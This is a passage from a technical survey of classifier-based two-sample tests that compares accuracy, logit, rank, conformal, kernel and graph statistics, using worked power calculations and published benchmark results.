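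Cai and colleagues average the logits of one sample and subtract the log of the ratio of the sample sizes. This approximates the statistic in the Neyman-Pearson bound described earlier, and with an ideal classifier it estimates the ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergence. On held-out data, it gives the same permutation p-value as Cheng and Cloninger's statistic, because shuffling labels leaves the total of all the logits fixed, so one sample's average determines the other's. But Cai and colleagues train and score on the same records, and retrain and rescore after every shuffle, as Friedman does. If the classifier gives a record a score of exactly 0 or 1, which a random forest can easily do, the logit is infinite.

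*Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (Kim, Lee and Lei, 2018) avoids this problem by using the squared deviation of the scores from π, which always lies between 0 and 1. If P = Q, the ideal score equals π for every record, so the statistic measures how far the scores are from that constant. Labels enter the formula only through π, so shuffling the held-out labels doesn't change the statistic. The analyst has to shuffle the training labels and train a new classifier each time. An overfitted classifier gives scores far from π even after a shuffle, which raises the cutoff and lowers the power.

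If the classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, the null distribution is available without shuffling. Kim and colleagues prove that n/(π(1 − π)) times the squared deviation, where n is the total number of records, is the same as Hotelling's statistic for large n. The scaled deviation then has a chi-squared distribution under the null hypothesis, with one degree of freedom per variable, and the same power as Hotelling's test against small shifts in the mean. Cai and colleagues proposed almost the same statistic, the variance of the scores, and found that it sometimes did slightly better than their average logit, particularly with random forests.

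### A cutoff in the wrong place

Accuracy can lose information because the cutoff of one half may be in the wrong place, and because even a well-placed cutoff discards how far each score is from it.

Suppose an analyst trains a classifier to distinguish real records from artificial ones, and each record's score is the estimated probability that it is real. If 60% of the training records were real, a classifier that has learned only a little will give every record a score near 0.6. Say the held-out set has 500 records of each kind. The real records' scores are spread evenly between 0.57 and 0.67 (mean 0.62), and the artificial records' scores are spread evenly between 0.51 and 0.61 (mean 0.56).

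Every score is above one half, so the classifier labels all 1,000 records real. This is correct for the 500 real records and wrong for the 500 artificial ones, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. But the AUC is 0.92, more than twenty standard deviations above chance.

The analyst can fix this by moving the cutoff to the median of the pooled held-out scores, here 0.59, which raises the accuracy to 80%. The median does not depend on the held-out labels, so a test that shuffles them is still valid.

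Kim and colleagues describe a case in which this happens with balanced training data. They drew 50 records from each of two normal distributions with independent variables. Every variable had mean 0 and variance 1 in the first sample, and mean 0.2 and variance 1.2 in the second. With many variables, the squared distance per variable is close to 2 between two records of the first sample, 2.24 between records of different samples, and 2.4 between two records of the second. Records from both samples are therefore closest to records of the first. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives nearly every record a score below one half, and its accuracy falls to chance.

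As the number of variables increased from 5 to 75, the accuracy test lost power, although each new variable added evidence. The power of the squared-deviation test on the same classifier rose steadily. In the limit, even the AUC would fail on held-out data, because every score would be zero and all the records would tie. The squared deviation would still work because it compares the scores with π, and scores of zero are very unusual after the labels are shuffled.

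### A cutoff in the right place

Now suppose the cutoff is ideal. The score, or its logit, is normally distributed with variance 1 in both samples, with mean −δ/2 last month and δ/2 this month, so the ideal cutoff is zero. Each month has n held-out records, and δ is small.

The difference between the two average scores has mean δ and standard deviation √(2/n). Its signal-to-noise ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation, is

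δ√(n/2).

The accuracy is Φ(δ/2). The normal density at its centre is 1/√(2π), so for small δ the accuracy is about ½ + δ/(2√(2π)). With 2n records, its standard deviation is 1/(2√(2n)). Dividing the excess over one half by this gives

δ√(n/π).

The accuracy's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times that of the mean score. Both ratios grow with the square root of n, so accuracy needs π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many held-out records to reach the same power. Its efficiency relative to the mean score is 2/π, or 64%. The same calculation for the AUC gives 3/π, or 95%, so using only the ranks of the scores loses very little power.

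In the earlier example of a measurement whose average rises by half a standard deviation, an accuracy test with 100 held-out records has 63% power. With the same number of records, a test of the mean score has 80% power and the rank-sum test has 79%. To reach 80% power, the accuracy test needs about 157 records and the mean-score test needs about 99.

A misplaced cutoff makes the loss worse. If it is t standard deviations from the midpoint, the efficiency of the best accuracy test, one that allows for the classifier's preference for one answer, is

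φ(t)² / (Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))),

where φ is the standard normal density. This is 2/π at t = 0. At t = 1 accuracy needs about 2.3 times as many records as the mean score, and at t = 2 about 7.6 times as many.

These figures cover only the held-out records and treat the classifier as fixed. Ramdas and colleagues obtain a different constant, 1/√π, for a linear discriminant that has to learn weights for many variables. The next section discusses that result.

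Simulations with trained classifiers mostly favour the scores too. Kim and colleagues compared a random forest's squared deviation with its accuracy on samples of 20 records each, with 5 to 400 variables. The squared deviation had more power in all 48 settings, by 2 to 18 percentage points. The gap was largest, at 47% against 29%, when all 200 variables had a smaller variance in one sample. Cai and colleagues used 100 records per sample and 100 variables, with the shift either in one variable or spread evenly over all of them. Each accuracy test had less power than their average-logit test with the same classifier. However, they trained on all the data for the average-logit test and used two-fold cross-validation for accuracy, so part of that gap may come from the smaller training sets.

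Cheng and Cloninger's results are more mixed. Replacing each logit in their statistic with its sign gives the accuracy, apart from a constant, so the comparison isolates the effect of thresholding. The logits gave more power when one sample had a larger variance or a small extra cluster in the tail. When the two samples differed only in their means, the two statistics performed about equally well, although the calculation above favours the logits. The logits' advantage may be smaller than the formula predicts when the classifier is a neural network with its own errors.

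### Turning each score into a p-value

*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, ICML 2026) makes the strongest case for ranks. It builds on a test from *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020).

The basic quantity is the conformal p-value. Take one held-out patient from this month, with score s̃, and compare that score with the scores of m held-out patients from last month, the calibration set. The conformal p-value is

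U = (A + ξ(1 + B)) / (m + 1),

where A is the number of calibration scores above s̃, B is the number equal to s̃, and ξ is a random number between 0 and 1. (Bansal and colleagues score by the probability of the first sample, so their inequality runs the other way.) If nine calibration patients include one with a higher score and no ties, U is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2.

Under the null hypothesis the ten patients are exchangeable, so this month's patient is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The random number ξ spreads each rank evenly over its own tenth of the interval from 0 to 1, so U is exactly uniform on that interval for any classifier and any m.

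If P and Q differ and the classifier ranks well, U tends to be small. With unlimited calibration records, its average is 1 − AUC, which is 0.36 for the shift of half a standard deviation, compared with 0.5 under the null hypothesis. One patient provides very little evidence, so the test has to combine many p-values. Bansal and colleagues give two ways to do this.

The *uniform* test draws a new calibration set for every patient from this month, so the p-values are independent, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether they are uniform. This test is exact, meaning that its type I error rate is correct at any sample size. However, it needs a lot of data from P. With 500 patients from this month and calibration sets of size m = 10, the hospital would need 5,000 held-out patients from last month. The test suits problems in which P is a simulator that can easily produce many records.

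The *multiple* test uses one calibration set for everybody, so it needs no more data than the standard C2ST. The p-values are no longer independent, because a calibration set with unusually low scores makes all of them smaller. Hu and Lei dealt with this in the 2024 version of their paper, and without a shift in the records their statistic simplifies to

T = (½ − Ū) / (σ̂/√n₀),

where Ū is the average of the p-values and σ̂ is an estimated standard deviation that allows for the sharing. T is approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis, so this test is valid only for large samples.

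Ū is 1 − AUC, except in how it handles ties. The multiple test is therefore the Mann-Whitney test on held-out scores with an estimated standard error, close to what Friedman suggested in 2003. Shuffling the held-out labels instead gives an exact p-value without extra data.

Hu and Lei address a harder problem, the conditional two-sample test described earlier, in which the records themselves have shifted. They also correct for the shift with weights, here on the calibration records. The p-values are exact only if the weights are right, and a classifier has to estimate them. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) extends this strategy by averaging localised p-values, which rely more on calibration records close to the one being tested.

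Without such a shift, a weak classifier costs only power, and Bansal and colleagues prove a limit on the cost for the uniform test. Let r be the true density ratio and r̂ the classifier's estimate of it, and suppose the average of (r̂ − r)² over records from Q is at most ε². Write U for the conformal p-value when the score is the true ratio and Û for the one the classifier produces. Then, for a large enough calibration set,

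E[Û] − E[U] ≤ O(ε^(2/3)).

The exponent 2/3 comes from counting wrongly ordered pairs. The average p-value rises only when the classifier reverses the order of two records, which requires an error larger than the gap between their true ratios. For any threshold t, pairs with a gap below t are rare and reversing one adds little, so together they contribute at most a constant times t². Reversing a pair with a wider gap requires an error above t, so those pairs contribute at most a constant times ε/t. Choosing t proportional to ε^(1/3) minimizes the sum of these two bounds, which is then proportional to ε^(2/3).

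The proof assumes that nearly tied pairs are not too common, so it does not cover a density ratio that is constant over large regions. The constants also depend on P and Q, and the guarantee is weak when P and Q are close. For a small shift δ, the bound is roughly δ^(1/3)ε^(2/3), while the ideal AUC exceeds one half by an amount proportional to δ, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is smaller than some multiple of δ. This is unavoidable, since a classifier that gives every record the same score has an error of about δ and no power. Bansal and colleagues prove a similar result for the multiple test, in which the relative change in T is of order ε^(2/3).

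In a simple example of theirs, two normal distributions in two dimensions differ by 0.5 in the mean of one variable. Moving the classifier's boundary sideways quickly destroys the power of the standard C2ST but doesn't affect the conformal tests, because the order of the scores stays the same. Rotating the boundary reduces the power of both. At 60 degrees the shift in the scores is halved, so any test needs four times as many records for the same power. At 90 degrees the scores contain no information about the difference, and the power is 5%.

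### The gravitational-lensing experiment

Their most realistic test comes from astronomy. The gravity of a massive object distorts the image of a galaxy behind it, and astronomers want to reconstruct the original image. A generative model can draw plausible originals given a distorted image, and the test checks whether it draws them from the correct distribution. Bansal and colleagues used small images of 256 pixels and a sampler whose bias they could set anywhere from 0 (exact) to 1 (fully biased). They also weakened the classifier by mixing its trained weights with random ones, from 0 (fully trained) to 1 (random). The entries are rejection rates at the 5% level.

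| Setting | Standard C2ST | Multiple test | Uniform test (m = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, bias 0 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Trained classifier, bias 0.50 | 14% | 24% | 16% |
| Trained classifier, bias 0.60 | 28% | 50% | 66% |
| Trained classifier, bias 0.70 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| Trained classifier, bias 0.80 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full bias, classifier degraded to 0.70 | 92% | 98% | 100% |
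| Full bias, classifier degraded to 0.80 | 40% | 74% | 86% |
| Full bias, classifier degraded to 0.90 | 14% | 30% | 16% |
| Full bias, classifier degraded to 0.95 | 6% | 16% | 2% |

The standard C2ST and the multiple test can be compared fairly because they use the same number of records, whereas the uniform test uses 50 times as many records from the true distribution. Even so, the uniform test does worse than the multiple test when the classifier is almost random, and Bansal and colleagues recommend the multiple test for very weak classifiers.

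These rates come from only 50 replicates, so each rejection adds two percentage points. (The 5% in the first row would be two and a half rejections, so it must come from a different number of runs or be a misprint.) The 76% for the standard C2ST is compatible with a true power between about 63% and 86%, and the 92% for the multiple test with one between about 81% and 97%. These intervals overlap, but the multiple test did at least as well in every row, and the gap between 40% and 74% is too large to be chance.

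The small number of replicates matters more for a claim about a rival method. Bansal and colleagues call discriminative calibration, which trains a classifier with many classes, invalid in this experiment because it rejected 10% of the time at bias 0. That is five rejections out of 50. A test with a true rate of 5% would produce five or more about one time in ten, so one of the eight methods in the table could easily do so by chance. Simulation-based calibration, another baseline, also rejected 10% of the time, but they do not call it invalid. Their stronger evidence against discriminative calibration comes from other experiments, including one with 200 trials per setting in which it again rejected too often.

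The way they degraded the classifier probably also favours ranks. Mixing in random weights can push all the scores to the same side of one half, which ruins accuracy but may leave much of their order intact. Moving the cutoff to the median score might have recovered some of the lost power, but they did not test this. As we saw earlier, the power of the standard C2ST approaches 1 whenever the classifier's accuracy stays above one half by a fixed amount, so the test does not need a nearly ideal classifier, contrary to what Bansal and colleagues suggest. It fails when the accuracy is stuck at one half, as in the example with real and artificial records.

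### Where accuracy holds up

Friedman thought that, unlike the choice of classifier, the choice of one-variable statistic would probably not affect the power much. His examples (chi-squared, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Mann-Whitney and the t-test) all use the scores and not just the predicted classes, so his view doesn't necessarily apply to thresholding, though it is sometimes read that way. It fits the small difference in power between the mean score and the rank-sum test for normal scores.

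Accuracy sometimes loses little. In an example from Cheng and Cloninger, one sample was standard normal, and 8% of the other came from a narrow cluster around 3. For an ideal classifier, they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.271 for the logits and 0.259 for accuracy. Squaring the ratio of these values shows that accuracy needs only about 9% more records to match the logits, compared with 57% more for a small shift.

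Overconfident scores can reverse the ranking of the test statistics. In the example of the half-standard-deviation shift, the ideal logits average 0.25 higher this month than last. Suppose the hospital holds out 500 patients from each month and the classifier mistakenly gives ten of this month's patients a score of 0.000001. Their logits are about −13.8, which lowers this month's average by 0.28, more than the original difference. The same mistakes reduce the accuracy only from about 60% to about 59%. The AUC also falls only slightly, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on how extreme they are.

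The efficiency of each statistic depends on the shape of the score distribution. For a small shift and a cutoff at the midpoint, standard formulas give the following efficiencies relative to the mean score. A statistic with a value above 1 needs fewer records than the mean score does.

| Distribution of the scores | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Logistic (slightly heavier tails) | 0.82 | 1.10 |
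| Laplace (much heavier tails) | 2.00 | 1.50 |

When the scores follow a Laplace distribution, a test based on accuracy needs half as many records as one based on the mean score, and fewer than one based on the AUC. The rank-sum test, which is equivalent to testing the AUC, is optimal for detecting small shifts only when the scores follow a logistic distribution, although Clémençon and colleagues describe it as optimal without that condition.

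Ties are the main weakness of the rank statistics. If a classifier produces only two different scores, as a decision tree with a single split does, then the AUC is the average of the accuracies in the two samples, and ranking gains nothing. Less extreme ties have a milder effect, but a network that rounds its output or returns exactly 1 for many records still loses the order among them. Bansal and colleagues therefore advise using the logit before any rounding or clipping. The usual formula for the variance of the AUC also gives too large a value when there are many ties, so a test that ignores them is conservative.

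The AUC has another weakness, unrelated to ties, because it gives equal weight to every part of the ranking. Suppose 5% of this month's patients have a new infection, and the classifier gives each of them a score near 0.95. Everyone else gets a score just below one half, with small random differences. With 500 held-out patients per month, the 25 infected patients raise the AUC to only about 52.5%, for a p-value of about 0.09. Thresholding the scores at one half also gives an accuracy of 52.5%. But all 25 "this month" predictions are correct, and Fisher's exact test gives that a p-value of about 2 in 100 million. The mean logit difference also detects the infection, at about five standard deviations.

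Clémençon and colleagues' framework allows for this case by summing a function φ of each rank divided by N + 1, instead of the ranks themselves, where N is the total number of held-out records. Taking φ(u) = u gives the ordinary rank-sum test, while φ(u) = u^q with a large q, or a φ that is zero below some cutoff, gives more weight to the highest scores. If the hospital counted only the 50 highest scores, it would expect about 37 of them to come from this month instead of 25, which would give a p-value of about 0.0002. These statistics also have known null distributions because they depend only on the ranks, but the hospital would have to choose φ before seeing the held-out scores.

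## How sensitive is the test compared with the alternatives?

When records are scarce and the analyst knows what kind of difference to expect, a test built for that difference is usually more sensitive than a classifier. A classifier or another learned test usually does better when records are plentiful and nobody can describe the difference in advance. Published comparisons support both points, though some seem at first to contradict each other.

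### Tests on means, kernels and graphs

Stolte and colleagues count 118 methods for comparing datasets, excluding those that compare only means. Most experiments compare classifier-based tests with three kinds of alternatives.

Hotelling's test measures the distance between the average records of the two samples. If x̄ and ȳ are the two vectors of averages and Σ̂ is the pooled covariance matrix, the statistic is

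(x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ).

The inverse covariance in Hotelling's test gives more weight to a gap in a direction where patients vary little. Ramdas and colleagues prove that for normal distributions with equal covariances, no test has better worst-case power than Hotelling's against a shift in the means, as long as the number of variables stays small relative to the number of records. When there are about as many variables as records, Σ̂ is a poor estimate of the covariance and the test loses power. Variants of the test simplify the estimate, for instance by ignoring the covariances between variables.

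Kernel tests start from a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two records are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the averages of f under P and Q, over all functions f of limited size that the kernel can build. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the usual estimate of its square:

average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

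If P = Q, the three terms cancel on average. The width of the usual Gaussian kernel sets the distance at which two records stop counting as similar. A test with the wrong width can miss an obvious difference.

Graph-based tests join similar records in the pooled data and count how many links connect records from the same sample. Friedman and Rafsky proposed one in 1979, using the shortest network that connects all the records. Another version joins each record to its nearest neighbours. If each record has one neighbour, the count equals the number of records a nearest-neighbour classifier would classify correctly when holding out one record at a time. This version therefore resembles a classifier test without separate training and test sets, but Ramdas and colleagues left a direct comparison to future work.

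### Conference papers and faces

The best-known evidence for classifiers comes from Lopez-Paz and Oquab. They sorted papers from a machine-learning conference into Bayesian inference, deep learning, learning theory and neuroscience, then used each test to tell two categories apart. The alternatives included two versions of MMD and the mean embedding (ME) test. One version of MMD compares all pairs of records, and the other is faster because it uses each record in only one comparison. The ME test compares the samples' average similarity to a few well-chosen points. The table gives power at a significance level of 0.01 over 500 trials.

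| Contrast | Neural C2ST | MMD, all pairs | MMD, fast | ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference / deep learning | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Bayesian inference / learning theory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Bayesian inference / neuroscience | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Learning theory / deep learning | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Learning theory / neuroscience | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |

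The classifier's power is at most about 12 percentage points higher than that of the all-pairs MMD and the best-tuned ME test. Its lead is usually much larger over the fast MMD and over a less carefully tuned ME test, whose power fell as low as 3%. The lead is also larger over SCF, another kernel test, which compares smoothed characteristic functions of the two samples at a few points. Even the better version of SCF had a power of only 59% to 84% on the five contrasts. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the classifier had a power of 99.7%, and the all-pairs MMD had 100%.

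Lopez-Paz and Oquab did not include a test on means in either experiment. Word frequencies differ between papers from different fields, so a test on average word frequencies might also have done well. They did include specialised tests in a one-dimensional experiment, where the task was to distinguish a normal distribution from a Student's t-distribution with the same mean and variance. One of these, the Kuiper test, a relative of Kolmogorov-Smirnov that works only on one-dimensional data, did best, with the neural C2ST and ME close behind.

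### What accuracy costs when only the means differ

Ramdas and colleagues calculated exactly how much power is lost by using a classifier in one case, where two normal distributions have the same covariance and slightly different means, and the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of records. The power formula for the held-out accuracy of Fisher's linear discriminant matches that of the corresponding Hotelling-type test, except that the signal is multiplied by 1/√π ≈ 0.564. The accuracy test therefore needs about 1.77 times as much data to reach the same power.

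A short calculation shows where the factor comes from. Let each sample have N records and d independent variables with variance 1, and let |δ| be the length of the shift in the means. When the shift is small and d is large, the signal-to-noise ratios are approximately

- N|δ|² / (2√(2d)) for the best test on means;
- N|δ|² / (4√d) for the difference in average held-out score, with half the data used for training;
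- √(2/π) times the line above for held-out accuracy.

Splitting the data multiplies the ratio by 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and thresholding multiplies it by a further 0.80, as in the last section, for a combined factor of 1/√π ≈ 0.56. If the test on means has 80% power at the 5% level, the test on the average held-out score has about 55% power and the test on accuracy has about 40%.

Thresholding requires less extra data here than in the last section, where accuracy needed 1.57 times as many held-out records. That calculation kept the classifier fixed. Here more records also improve the classifier, so the signal grows in proportion to N instead of √N, and 25% more data makes up for the thresholding. Using the ranks of the held-out scores would recover most of this loss, but not the loss from splitting the data.

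The gap narrows when the data have heavier tails. For a broad family of distributions with finite kurtosis, Ramdas and colleagues replace 1/√π with √2 times the density of a single variable at its centre. For a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, this gives 0.69, so the accuracy test needs 1.44 times as much data. Thresholding then loses only about 2% of the signal, and nearly all the remaining gap comes from the split.

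### Forty records and 23 variables

Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, studied the small datasets with many variables that are common in neuroscience and genetics. They generated 40 records of 23 independent normal variables and shifted every mean by the same amount. They compared nine ordinary two-sample tests with seven tests based on the accuracy of a linear classifier, using permutation p-values for all of them. The ordinary tests had more power, most clearly for shifts of intermediate size.

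The pattern held with 400 records and 230 variables. It also held, less strongly, for heavy-tailed data, and when the outcome followed a logistic model instead of a simple shift. When only one variable differed, tests designed for such sparse shifts did best. The exception came with correlated variables. If the shift lay in a direction in which the data vary little, neither kind of test was clearly better, and methods without regularisation won. (Regularisation shrinks or simplifies a model's estimates to reduce noise.)

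The researchers also reanalysed brain scans of about 200 people, each of whom heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. They tested whether activity in each small brain region differed between the two kinds of sound. A test on means found 1,232 regions, and a test using the accuracy of a linear support vector machine found 441, including 399 that the test on means also found. Nobody knows which regions truly respond, but both analyses used the same permutations and limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. If that limit held, about 60 false discoveries would be expected among the 1,232 regions, far fewer than the 833 that only the test on means found.

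Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest three main causes for the difference.

Data splitting is the most straightforward reason a classifier-based test can be less sensitive than the alternatives. In one study, researchers used four-fold cross-validation, so every record counted toward the accuracy, but each classifier learned from only three quarters of the data. They argue that averaging over folds still uses data less efficiently than fitting one statistic to all of it.

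They also point out that analysts tune classifiers for prediction, which is the wrong goal for a test. A support vector machine with strong, fixed regularisation had more power than one whose regularisation was chosen by cross-validation. They argue that good prediction requires reasonable estimates of the whole difference between the means, while a test has to get only the largest parts right, so more bias is acceptable if it reduces noise.

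The remaining cause is discreteness. With 20 held-out records, accuracy can take only 21 values. A binomial test at the 5% level needs at least 15 correct predictions to reject, because a threshold of 14 would give a false alarm 5.8% of the time, so its actual type I error rate is only 2.1%. Rosenblatt and colleagues think this coarseness is why they never found an accuracy test preferable, and they note that large-sample theory doesn't account for it. But coarseness alone can't explain their results, because the ranking was much the same with 400 records, where coarseness should have mattered much less. Splitting and thresholding reduce power at every sample size, as the factor of 1/√π shows.

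Their best classifier-based remedy was the leave-one-out bootstrap. It trains many classifiers on records drawn with replacement and scores each record using only the classifiers that were not trained on it, much as a random forest does. This raised power, but the tests on means were still more powerful.

### Choosing between a tailored test and a learned one

Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend ordinary two-sample tests over tests based on classifier accuracy. Their evidence comes from linear classifiers on data with about as many variables as records. In most of their simulations, the two samples differed by a shift in the means, which most of the rival tests are designed to detect. They did not try neural networks or a statistic based on the classifier's scores.

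Ramdas and colleagues reconcile the two sets of results in their advice to practitioners. If data are scarce or have little structure, and the analyst can specify a meaningful difference for which a powerful test exists, they recommend that test. If data are plentiful or highly structured and the difference is hard to specify, they recommend a flexible classifier. They give the example of images of two beetle species, where nobody could say in advance which combination of pixels should differ. They describe this advice as intuition from their own and others' experiments, and say a full theoretical justification would be very challenging.

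Rosenblatt and colleagues reject the idea that only classifiers can find complicated differences, because an analyst can add products of variables to the records, or use a kernel, and then apply an ordinary test. This works if the analyst knows which features to add. Otherwise the features must be learned from data, and 40 records are barely enough to estimate the covariances of the original variables. A hospital comparing the average temperature and pulse of 20 patients a month should therefore use Hotelling's test. If it has thousands of scans a month and no idea what might have changed, it has reason to train a model.

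### Learning the kernel

An analyst who wants to learn from the data need not train a classifier. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train a neural network to produce the kernel of an MMD test. *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing* (2024) describes the parts. A network φ turns each record into a list of features, and the kernel is

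k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y),

where κ compares the features, q compares the raw records, and ε is a weight between 0 and 1. Because of the ε term, the kernel still responds to differences that the network's features leave out. The training half of the data sets all the parameters so as to maximise the estimated power. The analyst then computes the MMD on the other half and shuffles the labels to get a p-value.

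Classifier tests are a special case of MMD tests in which the kernel is k(x, y) = h(x)h(y) for a single function h. The MMD is then the absolute difference between the averages of h in the two samples. If h is 1 where a classifier predicts "this month" and 0 elsewhere, that difference is the share of this month's patients it labels correctly minus the share of last month's it labels wrongly, or 2 × accuracy − 1. If h is the classifier's logit, the MMD is Cheng and Cloninger's statistic. A learned kernel can combine many such functions, and Liu and colleagues report that their tests generally improve on classifier tests.

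Kübler and colleagues keep the single function but show that an ordinary training objective already suits a test. Let Δ be the difference between the averages of h in two equally large samples, and v its average variance within a sample. The power of a test on held-out averages depends on Δ²/v. If we use h, suitably rescaled, to predict labels of 0 and 1, the smallest possible average squared error is

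¼ · v / (v + Δ²/4).

The squared error falls whenever Δ²/v rises, so the function that predicts the labels best also gives the most powerful test. Kübler and colleagues reach the same conclusion for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. An analyst can therefore use automated machine learning, software that tries and tunes many kinds of model, without changing its objective. Rosenblatt and colleagues' finding that tuning for prediction hurts the test does not necessarily contradict this, because they tuned for accuracy on very few records. Kübler and colleagues' result is about the ideal function, not about how much regularisation a small sample needs.

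Random forests are a simpler option. Hediger and colleagues say their tests need almost no tuning and work for any distribution of numerical records.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* compares these methods on two problems, using equal amounts of data. In the first, each record has ten variables and belongs to one of two clusters. The two samples have the same means and variances, but in one sample the first two variables have a correlation of +0.5 in one cluster and −0.5 in the other. In the second problem, one sample contains handwritten 3s, and the other has 10% of them replaced with 8s. Each sample has n records for training and n for testing, except that the test with many kernels uses all 2n for testing. Each power is an average over five training runs with 50 test sets each.

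| Test | Clusters, n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 | Digits, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard C2ST | 10% | 30% | 40% | 8% |
| C2ST with logits | 15% | 46% | 55% | 12% |
| Automated learning (Kübler) | 14% | 25% | 83% | 42% |
| Learned deep kernel (Liu) | 15% | 28% | 31% | 15% |
| Gaussian kernel, tuned width | 13% | 20% | 49% | 26% |
| Many kernels combined | 12% | 30% | 70% | 31% |
| Path-based test (one of four variants) | 20% | 66% | 96% | 67% |

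The logit test does better than the accuracy test in every column, but no established method is best in all of them. The deep kernel does worse than the logit test on the clusters with 1,000 records or more, whereas Liu and colleagues generally found the opposite. The deep kernel's power varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 36 points at n = 2,000, which suggests that training worked in some runs and failed in others.

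On the digits, a classifier that recognised 8s perfectly would find 20 of them in one held-out sample and none in the other, a result with a probability below one in a million under the null hypothesis. The standard C2ST's 8% therefore reflects how hard it is to learn from 20 contaminating images among 400.

Like Kübler and colleagues' test, the path-based test compares average held-out scores, but it computes them differently. The analyst trains one network per sample to recover records from noisy copies (or to predict a closely related quantity), then scores each held-out record by the difference between the two networks' errors on it. The path-based test's lead shows that training a classifier is not always the best way to learn a score.

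In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026) ran each experiment 1,000 times. Their "blob" data have two variables and nine clusters, and the samples differ only in the correlations within clusters. In their digit problem, one sample has all ten digits and the other lacks 4, 6 and 8. Here n is the number of records in each sample.

| Test | Records used for testing | Blobs, n = 180 | Blobs, n = 360 | Digits, n = 200 |
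|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-forest C2ST | Half | 18% | 56% | 43% |
| Automated learning | Half | 14% | 49% | 53% |
| Gaussian kernel, default width | All | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Gaussian kernel, width chosen on half | Half | 20% | 56% | 9% |
| Gaussian kernel, width chosen on extra data | All | 51% | 96% | 16% |
| Many kernels combined | All | 41% | 94% | 59% |
| English and colleagues' test | All | 53% | 100% | 77% |

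The kernel test's default width is the median distance between records. On the blobs this is more than 1, while the spread within a cluster is only 0.17, so the test can't detect the difference at any of these sample sizes. Choosing the width on half the records gives the kernel test about the same power as the random forest, and choosing it on extra data raises its power from 56% to 96%. The extra data doubles the total, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of splitting alone, but it suggests that splitting reduces the power of both methods.

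On the digits, by contrast, a single Gaussian kernel reaches only 16% even with extra data, far below the two classifiers. Comparing raw pixels at one kernel width distinguishes digits poorly, so learning helps more than losing the training records hurts. A combination of many kernels still does slightly better than the classifiers, and it doesn't require splitting the data.

English and colleagues' own test involves no training. It mixes one record from each sample, with most of the weight on the first, adds noise, and compares the results with mixtures that reverse the weights. If P = Q, the reversal makes no difference. English also co-wrote the study of the path-based test, and each paper's new test performs best in its own comparisons, so independent comparisons would be useful. This concern applies less to the results for the older methods.

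### One hundred records against ten thousand

All these comparisons use two samples of equal size. In October 2026 Zhou and Yu tested samples of very unequal size, using the method described earlier, which trains a separate classifier on each block of the larger sample.

Their first simulation had 200 heavy-tailed variables, with 100 records in the smaller sample and between 400 and 19,900 in the larger. When the populations were identical and the ratio was 199 to 1, the plain C2ST never rejected in 1,000 trials at the 5% level. The enhanced block method rejected between 6.5% and 7.4% of the time, depending on the correlations between variables, so it rejects slightly too often at this ratio. When they shifted some of the means by 0.1, the block methods had much more power than the other classifier tests, although MMD sometimes had more power than the block methods when the variables were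 strongly correlated and many had shifted.

For real data, Zhou and Yu used small networks of Bitcoin transactions that other researchers had labelled as lawful or suspicious. They kept only networks with at least three nodes (groups of addresses that seem to share an owner), which left 60,546 lawful networks and 1,525 suspicious ones. They repeatedly drew 100 suspicious networks and a larger number of lawful ones, and trained neural networks designed for graphs. They compared their method with weighting the rare class more heavily, duplicating its records, and using a kernel test for graphs.

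| Lawful networks | Plain C2ST | Weighted | Duplicated | Graph kernel | Enhanced blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16.0% | 38.2% | 30.4% | 29.7% | 44.4% |
| 1,900 | 3.5% | 42.7% | 61.5% | 36.9% | 76.7% |
| 9,900 | 1.6% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 38.8% | 91.2% |

Adding lawful records lowers the power of the plain test and raises that of the block method. With 200 suspicious networks and 9,900 lawful ones, the block method's power reached 100%, against 22.5% for the plain test and 81.1% for the graph kernel. When both samples were lawful, the block method rejected the null hypothesis at most 4.5% of the time, so its power on these data does not come from excess type I errors.

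With 100 suspicious and 9,900 lawful networks, half of each go into training. This makes 99 blocks, each with its own classifier, and swapping the training and held-out halves requires 99 more classifiers. To save time, Zhou and Yu train the whole neural network once on each half and refit only its last layer for each block. Each half yields one combined p-value. At the 5% level, the test rejects if either p-value is at most 0.017 or both are at most 0.033.

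None of the rival classifier tests used ranks. The plain test fails largely because its cutoff of one half puts nearly every record in the larger class. A rank test based on the AUC needs no cutoff, so applying one to the same scores might have recovered some of the lost power with one classifier instead of 198.

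## How can the test watch for change while data keep arriving?

Every test so far uses a fixed amount of data and produces one result. But the hospital receives new patients every day and wants to know soon after the patient population changes. A common approach is to keep a reference window of old records, compare it with a window of recent ones, and repeat the comparison every day or week.

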